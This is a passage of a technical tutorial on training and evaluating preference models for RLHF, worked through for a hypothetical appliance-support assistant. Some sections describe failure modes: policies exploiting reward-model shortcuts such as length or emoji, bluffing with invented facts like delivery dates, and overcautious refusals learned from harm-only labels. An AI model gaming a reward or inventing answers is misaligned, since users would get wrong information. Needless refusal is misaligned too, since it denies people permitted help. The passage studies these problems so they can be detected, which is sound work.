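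During training, however, OpenAI had deliberately told its labellers to put helpfulness first, because teaching a model when to refuse raised design questions that it left for later. The preference model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one the evaluators applied. Unless the appliance company has a similar reason, it should give its labellers and evaluators the same document. In it, the company might tell them to prefer the friendlier reply only if both replies get the rules right.

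Anthropic's advanced instructions for raters gave examples and explained what was wrong with each bad reply. In one, a user asks for the price of a flight, and an exact figure is a terrible answer because the model had no way to look it up. Anthropic also told raters to choose a button near the middle when two answers were equally bad, to avoid rewarding either.

Labeling instructions improve with use, but changing them during data collection leaves contradictory labels in the data. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines nearly constant and thought this was why their preference model could learn from new batches without getting worse on old ones. So the appliance company should make its big revisions during the pilot. If the returns period later changes from 30 days to 60, the company can find and relabel the affected pairs.

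### Saved conversations, live chat and safety data

A rater can either judge the next reply in a saved conversation or chat with the model and choose between two replies at every turn. Meta's character team did both. Anthropic used live chat and got about four comparisons from each conversation.

Live chat reaches situations that the logs may not contain, such as a customer who keeps demanding a refund after the model has offered a replacement. It also makes the labels harder to check. The usual check is to give every rater some pairs that the researchers have already judged, but Bai and colleagues found that this suited open-ended conversations poorly. They tried having workers review each other's choices instead. Workers who discussed harder topics got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart, so some of the most useful conversations scored poorly.

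Lambert mentions another difficulty, prompted by a question from the researcher John Schulman. Raters who write their own prompts may favour replies that agree with them. For example, a rater who has spent four turns arguing for a refund may prefer the reply that grants it. Having different people write the prompts and judge the replies would avoid this, but it would make live chat impractical, because someone has to pick a reply before the conversation can continue. It would be safer for the appliance company to start with saved conversations and add live chat once its raters apply the rules consistently.

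For safety data, the important choice is which reply the rater marks. Marking the more harmful reply led to overcautious policies, so Bai and colleagues advise others to have people mainly choose the reply that takes the conversation in a better direction. This needs careful instructions, because workers in early trials got confused and often made errors when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply.

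The better of two replies can still be bad. In 35% of Llama 2's safety comparisons, both replies were unsafe. The appliance company could let raters rewrite a reply when both fail, as Meta's character team did for replies that broke a character's instructions. If a customer asks how to bypass a fryer's safety cut-off, the rater can write a reply that explains the danger and offers a repair.

### Choosing the labellers

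Anthropic and OpenAI chose their labellers in almost opposite ways. For its 2022 project, Anthropic invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About 20 prolific workers supplied some 80% of the data. The researchers evaluated these workers by the sophistication and variety of their messages, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting things also judge answers well. They didn't select for accurate labels. When they later checked 320 pairs, the researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

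OpenAI had learned to be stricter from an earlier project. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how it outsourced labelling to Scale AI with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Agreement was low, and the labellers rated the models' summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor.

In the 2020 summarization project, the researchers first compared many summaries and argued over their disagreements. They then wrote instructions and put new labellers through a paid trial, keeping those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers and show them where they differed. To detect drifting standards, the team repeated one kind of comparison in most batches and watched whether labellers' preferences on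 it changed. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of the data, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, about 40 people, had to pass a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which groups' sensitivities they could recognise. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings. The chosen labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, which took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening didn't obviously make rankings more consistent, though its main purpose was to find people who would notice harmful content.

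We can't tell from these percentages which method is better, because agreement depends heavily on how similar the answers are. Anthropic's approach was cheap and brought in varied conversations, and its policies improved without elaborate quality control. It suits projects where judging answers well takes mostly common sense and the team wants breadth. OpenAI's approach took thousands of labeller hours and a lot of researchers' time, but it let the researchers check whether labellers were applying the intended standard.

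The appliance company's situation is closer to OpenAI's, because questions about its returns policy have right answers. It should pay by the hour, since paying per comparison rewards haste, and limit how many labels one person provides. If 20 people provide most of the data, the preference model will learn their tastes along with the company's rules.

Language models can help find doubtful labels. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and with language models at a similar rate, which reached 90% in one case. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but that consistency could come from shared biases as easily as from accuracy. The company might therefore use a model to flag pairs for review, but shouldn't let it overrule the raters.

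### What 63% agreement means

Agreement of 63% looks poor, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. A more useful measure is how often a single label is correct. For a preference, the nearest thing to a correct answer is the choice most people would make if many labelled the same pair.

Suppose each of two labellers matches the majority view with probability *p*. They agree when both match it or both miss it, so their agreement rate *a* is

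$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With *a* at 63%, *p* is about 0.755, so roughly one label in four goes against the majority view. InstructGPT's *a* of 72.6% gives a *p* of about 0.84.

The formula assumes that both labellers are equally reliable, that every pair is equally hard, and that the labellers make mistakes independently. None of these assumptions is quite true. Anthropic's researchers were probably more careful than its crowdworkers, and if the researchers matched the majority view 90% of the time, the crowdworkers' figure falls to about 66%. Varying difficulty also lowers the estimate. If 26% of the pairs were so obvious that everyone agreed and the rest were coin tosses, agreement would again be 63%, but a single label would match the majority view only 63% of the time. For labellers of equal skill, 0.755 is therefore the most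 favourable estimate. Shared mistakes are a worse problem, because labellers who all fall for the refund promise will agree perfectly and the formula will count them as accurate.

OpenAI's summarization data allows a rough check of the independence assumption. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, so *p* is about 0.83, and the majority of three independent labels should match the majority view about 92% of the time. If the researchers were as reliable as one labeller, taking the majority of three labels should raise agreement with the researchers from 72% to 78%. It rose to 77%, so independence seems a fair approximation for that project.

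Noise in the labels also limits the accuracy that a preference model can show. A team usually measures accuracy as the share of held-out labels the model predicts. If *p* is 0.755, a model that always predicted the majority view would score only 75.5%, because the other labels are wrong. More generally, a model that matches the majority view with probability *q*, and whose errors are independent of the labeller's, has a measured accuracy of

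$$m = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A measured accuracy of 70% then corresponds to a *q* of about 89%, so the model is much better than it appears. Each extra point of measured accuracy means about two extra points of *q*, so small improvements in the model are easy to miss.

The same arithmetic suggests that Anthropic's 63% was too low. If it were right, a later preference model that scored 74% on held-out data from the project's first model would have matched the majority view 97% of the time, which is hard to believe. Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 pairs were a poor sample, because their preference model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

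One label per pair is usually enough for training. OpenAI collected single labels to cover more comparisons, and its preference model didn't improve when it left out the labellers with the lowest agreement. Test pairs should have several labels each, and Meta's experiment with three reviewers also supports this split between training and test pairs.

### Buying labels from a vendor

A company without its own raters can hire a data vendor. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. His example, a small contract, costs around $500,000. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks working out what good data looks like, and the buyer should expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

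This timetable works only if the training code is ready before the first delivery. The vendor needs to hear within days what is wrong with a batch, and the buyer can't say until it has trained on the data. Lambert describes unprepared teams that reach the last weeks with a model that has barely improved and must keep collecting comparisons between answers from models they don't trust. They may not be able to postpone deliveries, because vendors book their workers weeks or months ahead.

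The appliance company can practice on a public preference dataset. If it can load the data, train a preference model, score a test set and list the worst disagreements in one day, it is ready for a real batch. It also needs a way to collect answers from its latest model every week. Otherwise, the vendor's raters will still be comparing the old model's answers in week six.

New customers have little bargaining power with data vendors. According to Lambert, vendors favour well-known customers and those with large budgets, and some have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal action. Vendors often discount the first batches, which can lead a team to sign a contract before it knows whether the data helps. A small company should ask for the right to stop after a pilot and for a written definition of which batches it may reject. It should also check who may use or publish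 the data, since default terms often restrict this.

### The gate: a pilot before the full order

Suppose the appliance company plans to buy 10,000 pairs. It might begin by having several raters and two of its own support staff each label the same 200 pairs separately. The pairs on which people disagree matter more here than the average agreement rate.

The company should find the cause of each disagreement. If the rules don't cover the case, it must extend the written target. If a rater overlooked the delivery date, it should change the screen so the date is easier to see. Some pairs will contain two equally good replies and need no fix. Discussion can resolve many disagreements. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 95% of summary comparisons after talking them over, compared with 65% to 80% before. The staff should also read some pairs on which everyone agreed, because raters can all make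 the same mistake.

After revising the instructions, the company gives the raters 200 new pairs, because reusing the old ones would show only that people remember the discussion. Once the staff see few avoidable errors, the company can order about 2,000 pairs for a trial preference model, plus a separate test set with three labels per pair.

The team then trains the model on 250, 500, 1,000 and all 2,000 pairs, and plots its accuracy on the test set. If the labels follow a pattern that the model can learn, accuracy should rise with more data. In OpenAI's summarization project, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points. *Llama 2* reports that accuracy was still rising after more than a million comparisons. A pilot is much smaller than either project, and its curve may well be steeper, so these figures are only a rough guide.

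Noise can easily hide a rise of this size. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, chance typically moves an accuracy of 70% by about 1.4 points in either direction. The company should compare accuracy between the smallest and largest training sets, which would differ by 3.3 points at OpenAI's rate. It should also repeat each run with different random subsets and starting values. OpenAI trained 3 to 10 copies of its summary preference models because data order and starting values affected the results.

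A rising curve could also mean that the model is getting better at something trivial. If the longer reply wins 68% of the time in the test set, a preference model with 69% accuracy may have learned little more than to prefer longer replies. The company should compare its model with a rule that always picks the longer reply, and also test the model on pairs like the kettle case, where its staff are certain which reply is better.

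The company buys the remaining pairs only if accuracy rises with more data and the model handles the clear cases correctly. If accuracy stays flat, more of the same labels probably won't help. The raters may be guessing, the answers may be too alike, or the training code may have a bug, which the public dataset can reveal. If accuracy rises but the model still scores the refund promise higher, the raters are probably making the same mistake consistently, and the company has to revise the instructions before it pays for another batch.

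## Training the preference model

If the pilot goes well, the appliance company buys the rest of its 10,000 pairs and trains the preference model it will use to train the policy. The code for this is short, and one pass through the data is often enough. It is harder to choose which model to start from and to tell whether the trained model gives high scores to replies that follow the company's returns policy or just to long, cheerful ones.

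### From raters' choices to a loss

A preference model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score instead of predicting the next token. The input should contain everything the rater saw. Nie and colleagues gave Meta's preference models the character's instructions and the whole conversation. The appliance company's model needs the delivery date and the returns policy to distinguish permitted refunds from forbidden ones.

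The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer *i* has a hidden strength *p*ᵢ above zero and beats answer *j* with probability *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). If we write each strength as *e*^*r*, where *r* is the answer's score, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the first strength, we get

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. The likelihood of the whole dataset is a product of one such probability per pair, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Maximizing it is therefore the same as minimizing the average of

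$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

In the kettle example, the one-point gap gives answer A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so a loss that stays near 0.69 on held-out pairs means the model has learned nothing useful.

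Each label also pushes the gap wider or narrower, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other outcome. At a gap of one point, the model gives A a 73% probability of winning, so a vote for A widens the gap with a push of 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. If 73 of 100 raters vote for A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at one point. The model can therefore learn how strong a preference is from labels that record only the winner. Most pairs have a single label, so in practice the pushes balance across many similar pairs.

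Teams that record how strongly raters preferred one response can include that strength in the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap, using a larger margin for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the kettle pair's loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk, according to Lambert's online RLHF Book. The appliance company can leave it out too, especially since a gap trained with a margin no longer converts directly into a probability.

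### Learning from ready-made comparisons

Ten thousand pairs aren't many for teaching a model what makes one answer better than another. The internet contains millions of rough comparisons, such as votes on question-and-answer sites. In preference model pretraining, a model learns from these first and then from the team's own labels.

Anthropic introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using millions of pairs built from StackExchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. Training on these pairs first clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters when they were then fine-tuned on only 500 pairs for a new task, but it did little for smaller models. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 fine-tuning pairs.

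The format of the pretraining pairs also mattered. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" label in front of each answer and trained the model to score the correctly labelled version higher, instead of training it to rank a popular answer above an unpopular one. Labelling beat ranking by about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and by 2 points after 5,000. They suspected that a model pretrained on rankings has to unlearn the forum's order before it can learn a new one.

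Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba later tried this on a much larger scale in *WorldPM* (2025), training models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. StackExchange had worked better than Reddit or Quora in a smaller trial. Models trained only on its mathematics board predicted ordinary users' preferences about as well as models trained on the whole site, which suggests that much of what they learned wasn't specific to the subject.

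The team then fine-tuned the models on three preference datasets. One test pairs good answers with well-written ones that are wrong or off-topic. With about 7,000 fine-tuning pairs, forum pretraining raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this test from 78.9% to 86.6%. With about 800,000 pairs, accuracy rose only from 83.4% to 85.7%. The gains were smaller in predicting the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and a few other scores fell. A company with 10,000 pairs is close to the small end of this range, so it should probably start from a published model of this kind and doesn't have to repeat the pretraining itself.

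### Pretraining without any preferences

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a pretraining method that doesn't use anyone's opinion of what is good, not even forum votes. It trains a model to recognize whether two answers came from the same language model.

For each prompt, they took two answers from one model and a third from another, choosing the models at random from a large and varied pool. Their preference model scores two answers together, and they trained it with the same Bradley-Terry loss to score a pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. People then ranked three answers to each fine-tuning prompt. The best answer became the reference, and the preference model learned to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. During policy training, the preference model scores each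 new answer by its closeness to a reference answer, so every training prompt needs a reference answer.

On science and technical questions, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the answer people preferred 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional model. On creative writing, it scored 85.5% compared with 57.9%. These gaps probably overstate the method's advantage a little, because every test came with a top-ranked reference answer. The researchers also tried putting that answer in the other models' prompts, but those models hadn't been trained to use one.

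The results from policy training are more informative. Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, InternLM3, against several versions of the preference model and averaged its scores over 20 benchmarks:

| What trained the policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 56.5 |
| Imitation of the reference answers (SFT) | 56.4 |
| Conventional preference model | 59.7 |
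| Preference model that sees a reference | 60.8 |
| The same, with POLAR pretraining | 63.2 |

Pretraining accounts for just over a third of the total gain. Imitating the same reference answers produced no gain, so the improvement came from using them to grade the policy's own attempts.

To use this method, the appliance company would need a good reference answer for every training prompt, written by its staff or by a stronger model. That is realistic for common questions about returns, which have one right outcome. It makes less sense for an upset customer, because several quite different replies could be good and the method would reward resemblance to just one. Most of the 20 benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, coding and knowledge, so they provide little evidence about tone.

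### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The preference model described so far is pointwise, meaning it scores each answer without seeing the alternative. A pairwise model reads both answers together and predicts which one is better. Nie and colleagues trained one of each for Meta's characters, both starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The team used the pointwise model to train the policy because reinforcement learning requires a score for each new answer, and a pairwise model can't produce one without a second answer for comparison. Pointwise scoring also takes less computation when there are many candidates. Ranking 16 answers takes 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, which may not produce a consistent order.

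A pairwise model can detect when two replies differ only by one wrong date, which makes it attractive for evaluation. Its main weakness is that it may learn to favour whichever answer comes first. To counter this, Meta's team randomised the position of the better answer during training. It is also good practice to run each test pair in both orders.

Meta used both the pointwise and pairwise models to calculate win rates for new versions of the policy. The policy was trained against only the pointwise model's scores, so a version that exploited flaws in that model might still lose under the pairwise model. But both models were trained on the same labels, so the pairwise model doesn't protect against mistakes the raters shared.

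### Rubrics and judges that reason

A team can also skip training a preference model and ask a general language model to grade the answers. In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly gave these models a written rubric and let them reason about an answer before scoring it. The Olmo team, for example, used a language model to grade chat during reinforcement learning.

For the kettle complaint, a rubric might award three points for offering the free replacement, two for explaining that the return period has ended and one for asking for the order number, and subtract six for promising anything the rules forbid. The judge reads the policy and the reply, scores each item and adds up the points. Answer A gets 6. Answer B gets −6 because it promises something the rules forbid and its warm apology earns no points.

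This is useful for a company whose rules change. If the return period becomes 60 days, someone edits a sentence, whereas a trained preference model might need hundreds of new labels. Staff can also read the judge's reasoning when a score looks wrong. But the judge costs more to run because it may write several hundred tokens about every answer, while an ordinary preference model just processes the answer once.

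LLM judges have biases too. A standard judging prompt reproduced in the RLHF Book tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that these often affect the verdict. The book reports that judges tend to do worse than trained preference models on tests of preference prediction. The studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common, so the ranking may not hold for current judges.

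A rubric also rewards only what its writers thought to include. If it omits tone, the policy may become curt, because courtesy earns no points. The appliance company could reasonably use a rubric for the returns rules and a preference model for everything its staff find hard to write down. It should first test the judge on the pairs its staff have already labelled.

### Overfitting

A model with billions of parameters can memorize 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones. When this happens, the loss keeps falling on the training pairs but rises on held-out pairs. Held-out accuracy may not drop for a while, because the model may choose the same winners as before but with far too much confidence. If it scores the wrong answer five points higher, the loss on that pair is 5.0, about seven times the loss from guessing.

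The usual remedy is to stop after one pass through the data. Bai and colleagues did this in each phase of training, and the RLHF Book describes it as the most common practice. Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned for at least two passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. A team that saves the model regularly and checks it this way doesn't have to guess the right number of passes.

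Rankings can cause overfitting even within one pass over the data. If a rater ranks nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight different pairs. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs into the InstructGPT dataset as if they were unrelated, the preference model overfitted. The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses.

### Goals that pull in opposite directions

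Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. To see how the two interacted, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other.

A preference model that scores below chance has learned to prefer the wrong response. A model trained only on helpfulness, for example, will tend to prefer the more useful plan when someone asks for help with a robbery. A model trained only on harmlessness may prefer a refusal when someone asks for a recipe.

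Mixing the data largely solved this, and it worked best for large models. The researchers also tried multiplying the harmlessness part of the loss by a constant, because they had fewer harmlessness comparisons. Raising the constant from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion. Average accuracy across the two goals was highest with a constant of 2 or 3. Adding comparisons of summaries to the conversation data caused no conflict in the large models, which did as well on both as models trained on either alone.

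The appliance company's preference model will likely face a conflict between warmth and the rules. If both answers follow the rules in nearly all the company's pairs, the friendlier one will usually win, and the model may learn to prefer a friendly answer even when it promises a refund against the rules. Average accuracy would barely change because few pairs test this. The company should measure accuracy separately on pairs where the rules decide the winner, and add or upweight such pairs if it is low. It could also train separate models for warmth and rule-following and combine their scores, as Meta did for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2.

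### Length, formatting and other shortcuts

A preference model tends to learn length before completeness, because length is much easier to detect. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model was right on 82% of the pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had chosen the shorter one. If people chose the longer answer in 68% of a company's test pairs, a model with those accuracies would score 74% overall, which looks respectable despite the weak result on shorter answers.

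The first check is to split the test set by whether raters preferred the longer answer. The second is to compare how often the model and the raters pick answers with a given feature, such as greater length. If the model picks the longer answer 80% of the time and raters picked it 68% of the time, the model relies too much on length. Wang and colleagues found that preference models relied too much on both length and formatting, especially length.

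The company can test for a bias toward emoji and formatting even more directly by taking 100 good answers, adding an emoji or breaking the text into bullet points, and scoring both versions with the preference model. If the altered versions regularly score higher, the policy will soon learn to overuse emoji or bullet points.

In the Alibaba experiment, accuracy on the difficult pairs kept rising as the model trained on more data, without any loss on the easy ones, and larger models relied less on style. But this took millions of pairs, and a model trained on a company's 10,000 pairs will still rely mainly on shortcuts. The company can start from a model already trained on a large preference dataset, filter out pairs with extreme differences in length or emoji use, as Meta did, and collect more pairs in which the short, plain answer is better.

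A subtler shortcut is to reward answers that sound knowledgeable. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on a question about how US presidential elections work. The models strongly preferred a long, confident answer that gave the total number of electors as 270, which is actually the number needed to win, over an answer that admitted to not knowing. The researchers had written both answers, so these may have looked unlike anything in the training data. A support model could easily face the same choice between "I'll check that with a colleague" and an invented delivery date, so the company should include some pairs like this in its data.

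### More pairs or a bigger model

For their helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted a rough formula for accuracy, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of comparisons:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

The base of the logarithm isn't given. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point and doubling the model size adds about 0.5. Whatever the base, the model would have to be 4.4 times as large to match the effect of doubling the data.

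In OpenAI's summarization project, by contrast, doubling the model size added about 1.8 points, more than doubling the data did. The neat pattern also broke down when Bai and colleagues trained on OpenAI's summaries. So the company shouldn't use either result to set its budget. Its own pilot curve is a better guide to the value of more pairs, and the company can train two sizes of model on the same data to see what the larger one adds.

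The answer also depends on what the preference model has to judge. In the forum experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter model kept getting better at recognizing correct answers in mathematics, coding and general knowledge as it was given more data, while the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, didn't improve on any of these tests. More forum data didn't help models of any size judge matters of taste. After fine-tuning on the 7,000 pairs, the largest model predicted Chatbot Arena choices 66.7% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 64.9%, a difference of less than two points between models that differ tenfold in size. If the appliance company's model gets the rules right but misjudges tone, it probably needs more labels from the company's own raters.

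Accuracy may understate the value of a larger model, though. The two POLAR models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, predicted preferences about equally well. Yet when Dou and colleagues used them to train Llama 3.1 8B, the policy averaged 52.7 with the smaller model and 56.3 with the larger. The company should therefore lean towards the largest preference model it can afford to run during policy training, when that model must score every answer the policy writes.

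## Evaluating the preference model before training against it

The appliance company now has a preference model. Training the policy against it will magnify its errors, so the company should spend a few days testing it first. Some tests need only the pairs the company already has, while others need staff to write new answers or raters to compare them. The company should start with the tests that need no new data, because a model that fails those must be fixed whatever the other tests show.

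### Held-out accuracy and its margin of error

The first test is accuracy on held-out pairs. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 70% on 1,000 pairs, the margin is 2.8 points in either direction.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure on one kind of data. If a tenth of the test pairs are in Hungarian and the model guesses on those but scores 72% on the rest, its overall accuracy is still 69.8%. The company should therefore split the results by topic, language and conversation length. Each slice has a wider margin of error than the full test set, about 9 points for 100 pairs, so if the model scores poorly on a small slice, the company should label more test pairs of that kind before drawing conclusions.

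Some of these splits matter more than others. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were slightly more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation than on later ones, where accuracy was nearly constant. Meta's models, by contrast, were consistently less accurate in live chats than on saved conversations.

To compare two versions of a preference model, the company should test both on the same pairs and look only at the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and the new version is right on 65 of those. The new version is then three percentage points more accurate overall, and chance would typically produce a difference of only about one point. Someone who compared the two accuracies using their separate margins of error could easily have dismissed the improvement as noise.

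These margins assume independent pairs. Four pairs from one conversation about a kettle are not independent, because a single error in interpreting the complaint may cause the model to get all four wrong. When many pairs share conversations, the true margin is wider. The company can estimate it by repeatedly resampling whole conversations and recalculating the accuracy.

### Testing on labels that raters agree about

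Noise in single labels can hide real progress. Nie and colleagues demonstrated this at Meta by having three people separately label the same pairs from user traffic. They trained preference models on three versions of the data. One kept only the unanimous pairs, one kept all three labels even when they conflicted, and one used a single randomly chosen label per pair. They then tested every model on random single labels and on unanimous ones:

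| Training labels | Pointwise model, single labels | Pointwise model, unanimous labels | Pairwise model, single labels | Pairwise model, unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

If the team had tested only on single labels, it might have concluded that training had barely improved the pointwise model. On the unanimous labels, the gain was about four points. Averaging over all the pairs explains much of the difference. If 40% of the pairs were unanimous and the model improved by four points on those alone, its accuracy on the whole set would rise by only 1.6 points, which a test of 1,000 pairs can't reliably detect.

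Training on unanimous pairs alone brought no clear advantage. But Nie and colleagues warn that their raters judged how engaging a reply was, and that tasks with factual answers may need stricter rater agreement in the training data too.

Unanimous pairs also tend to be easy, so accuracy on them overstates how well the model handles ordinary traffic. The company should report both figures, and its staff should read a sample of the unanimous pairs in case all three raters overlooked the same line of the returns policy.

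### Accuracy on the next batch

Most teams set aside a random part of their data for testing. The test pairs then come from the same weeks, models and raters as the training pairs, so the test overstates the preference model's accuracy. At Meta, preference models typically did poorly on pairs from later months, as the November model did on December's. The September 2024 model predicted 72.5% of raters' choices on September's saved conversations, then 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the batches from October, November and December. In live chats, its accuracy started at 60.8% and fell to between 50% and 51.3%, which is hardly better than guessing.

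Each retraining brought accuracy on the newest saved conversations back to between 72% and 74%, but the next batch brought it down again.

A fairer test holds out the most recent data. The appliance company could train on the first five weeks of labels and test on the sixth. It should also label a couple of hundred pairs of answers from the exact model it is about to train, because the preference model will have to score that model's answers first.

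The source of the answers used to train a judge can affect the policy as well as the judge's test score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared judges trained on answers from three models, one of them the small Qwen model that the judges were meant to help. All the judges improved on test data resembling their own training data, but those trained on other models' answers didn't improve results on the final tasks, possibly because they generalised poorly to the Qwen model's answers.

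### Calibration

The company can check its model's calibration without buying any new labels:

1. For each test pair, convert the gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Sort the pairs by that probability and divide them into about ten equal groups.
3. In each group, count how often raters chose the answer with the higher score.
4. Plot the observed share against the average predicted probability.

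A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the model is overconfident. With 100 pairs in a group, chance alone can move a group up or down by eight or nine percentage points, so the overall pattern matters more than any one group.

Suppose the company's model predicts 90% in its most confident group and raters agree with it only 75% of the time. A prediction of 90% corresponds to a score gap of 2.2 points and a rate of 75% to a gap of 1.1, so the gaps in that group are twice as large as they should be. If the other groups are off by the same factor, halving every score fixes the calibration without changing which answer scores higher in any pair.

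The correction matters because policy training uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, the strength of optimization. In the earlier example, where raters slightly favoured the forbidden refund promise, doubling the scores would raise the trained policy's rate of such promises from 40% to 65%.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their preference models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness data and slightly underconfident when trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. They took this as a reason to trust the scores as a reward, at least for answers like those in the training data.

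Accuracy fell, however, on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and it kept falling as the threshold rose. Good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and their scores lie closer together. By the end of policy training most answers should be good, so the company should also calculate accuracy on the quarter of test pairs with the highest scores. If the preference model does little better than chance on those pairs, it will give policy training little reliable guidance once the answers reach that level.

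### Trap pairs

Anthropic's preference models were well calibrated on average but still made a few very confident mistakes. The best one was right on 86% of a set of comparisons that researchers wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while another team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same set. But in each of its three most confident errors, the model scored a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance, and the worst of these was on a question about US presidential elections.

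Three errors barely affect an average, but a policy trained against that model could learn to bluff whenever it didn't know something. The company should therefore list the test pairs on which its model most confidently contradicts the raters, and have someone read the top 50. It should also write trap pairs, in which its staff are certain which answer is better and the worse one has something tempting about it. For the support assistant, these might include:

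- a plain offer of a replacement against a warm promise of a forbidden refund
- "I'll check that with a colleague" against an invented delivery date
- a short, correct reply against a long one with the wrong warranty period
- a reply in the customer's Hungarian against a slightly fuller one in English
- a polite correction against agreement with a customer who has misread the rules

The easiest way to write a trap is to take a good reply and change one fact, so that nothing else can explain the model's choice. But artificial errors may be too easy to spot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of preference models with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and other skills. For the factual questions, some wrong answers came from models told to insert subtle errors, and others were mistakes that models made unprompted.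 The unprompted mistakes were harder for preference models to detect. The company should therefore add real mistakes from its starting model's answers to its hand-written traps.

*RewardBench 2* also contains questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good preference model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones. The company can build a similar test by writing five acceptable replies to the kettle complaint and three that break the rules. If the acceptable replies' scores span two points and the lowest is only half a point above the refund promise, policy training will reward certain phrasing more than following the rules.

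Passing a few traps proves little. If the model gets all 30 traps of one type right, its true failure rate on that type could still be as high as 10%. With 100 traps and no failures, the upper limit is about 3%.

### Best-of-n sampling

In all the tests so far, the preference model scores answers that it played no part in selecting. During policy training, it will reward the highest-scoring answers the policy can find, and its mistakes do the most damage on those answers. Best-of-n sampling is the easiest way to see such answers because it doesn't require training a policy. The starting model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the preference model scores them. People then compare the highest-scoring answer with an ordinary one from the same starting model, without knowing which is which.

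The appliance company could do this with 300 development prompts and 16 answers to each. If the preference model ranked answers perfectly and raters never made mistakes, the selected answer would beat a fresh ordinary answer 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time. If a single label matches the majority view only three-quarters of the time, that maximum falls to about 72%. If the preference model has learned nothing, the selected answer would win 50% of the time. A win rate of 60% on 300 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, is good evidence that choosing answers by score gives better ones.

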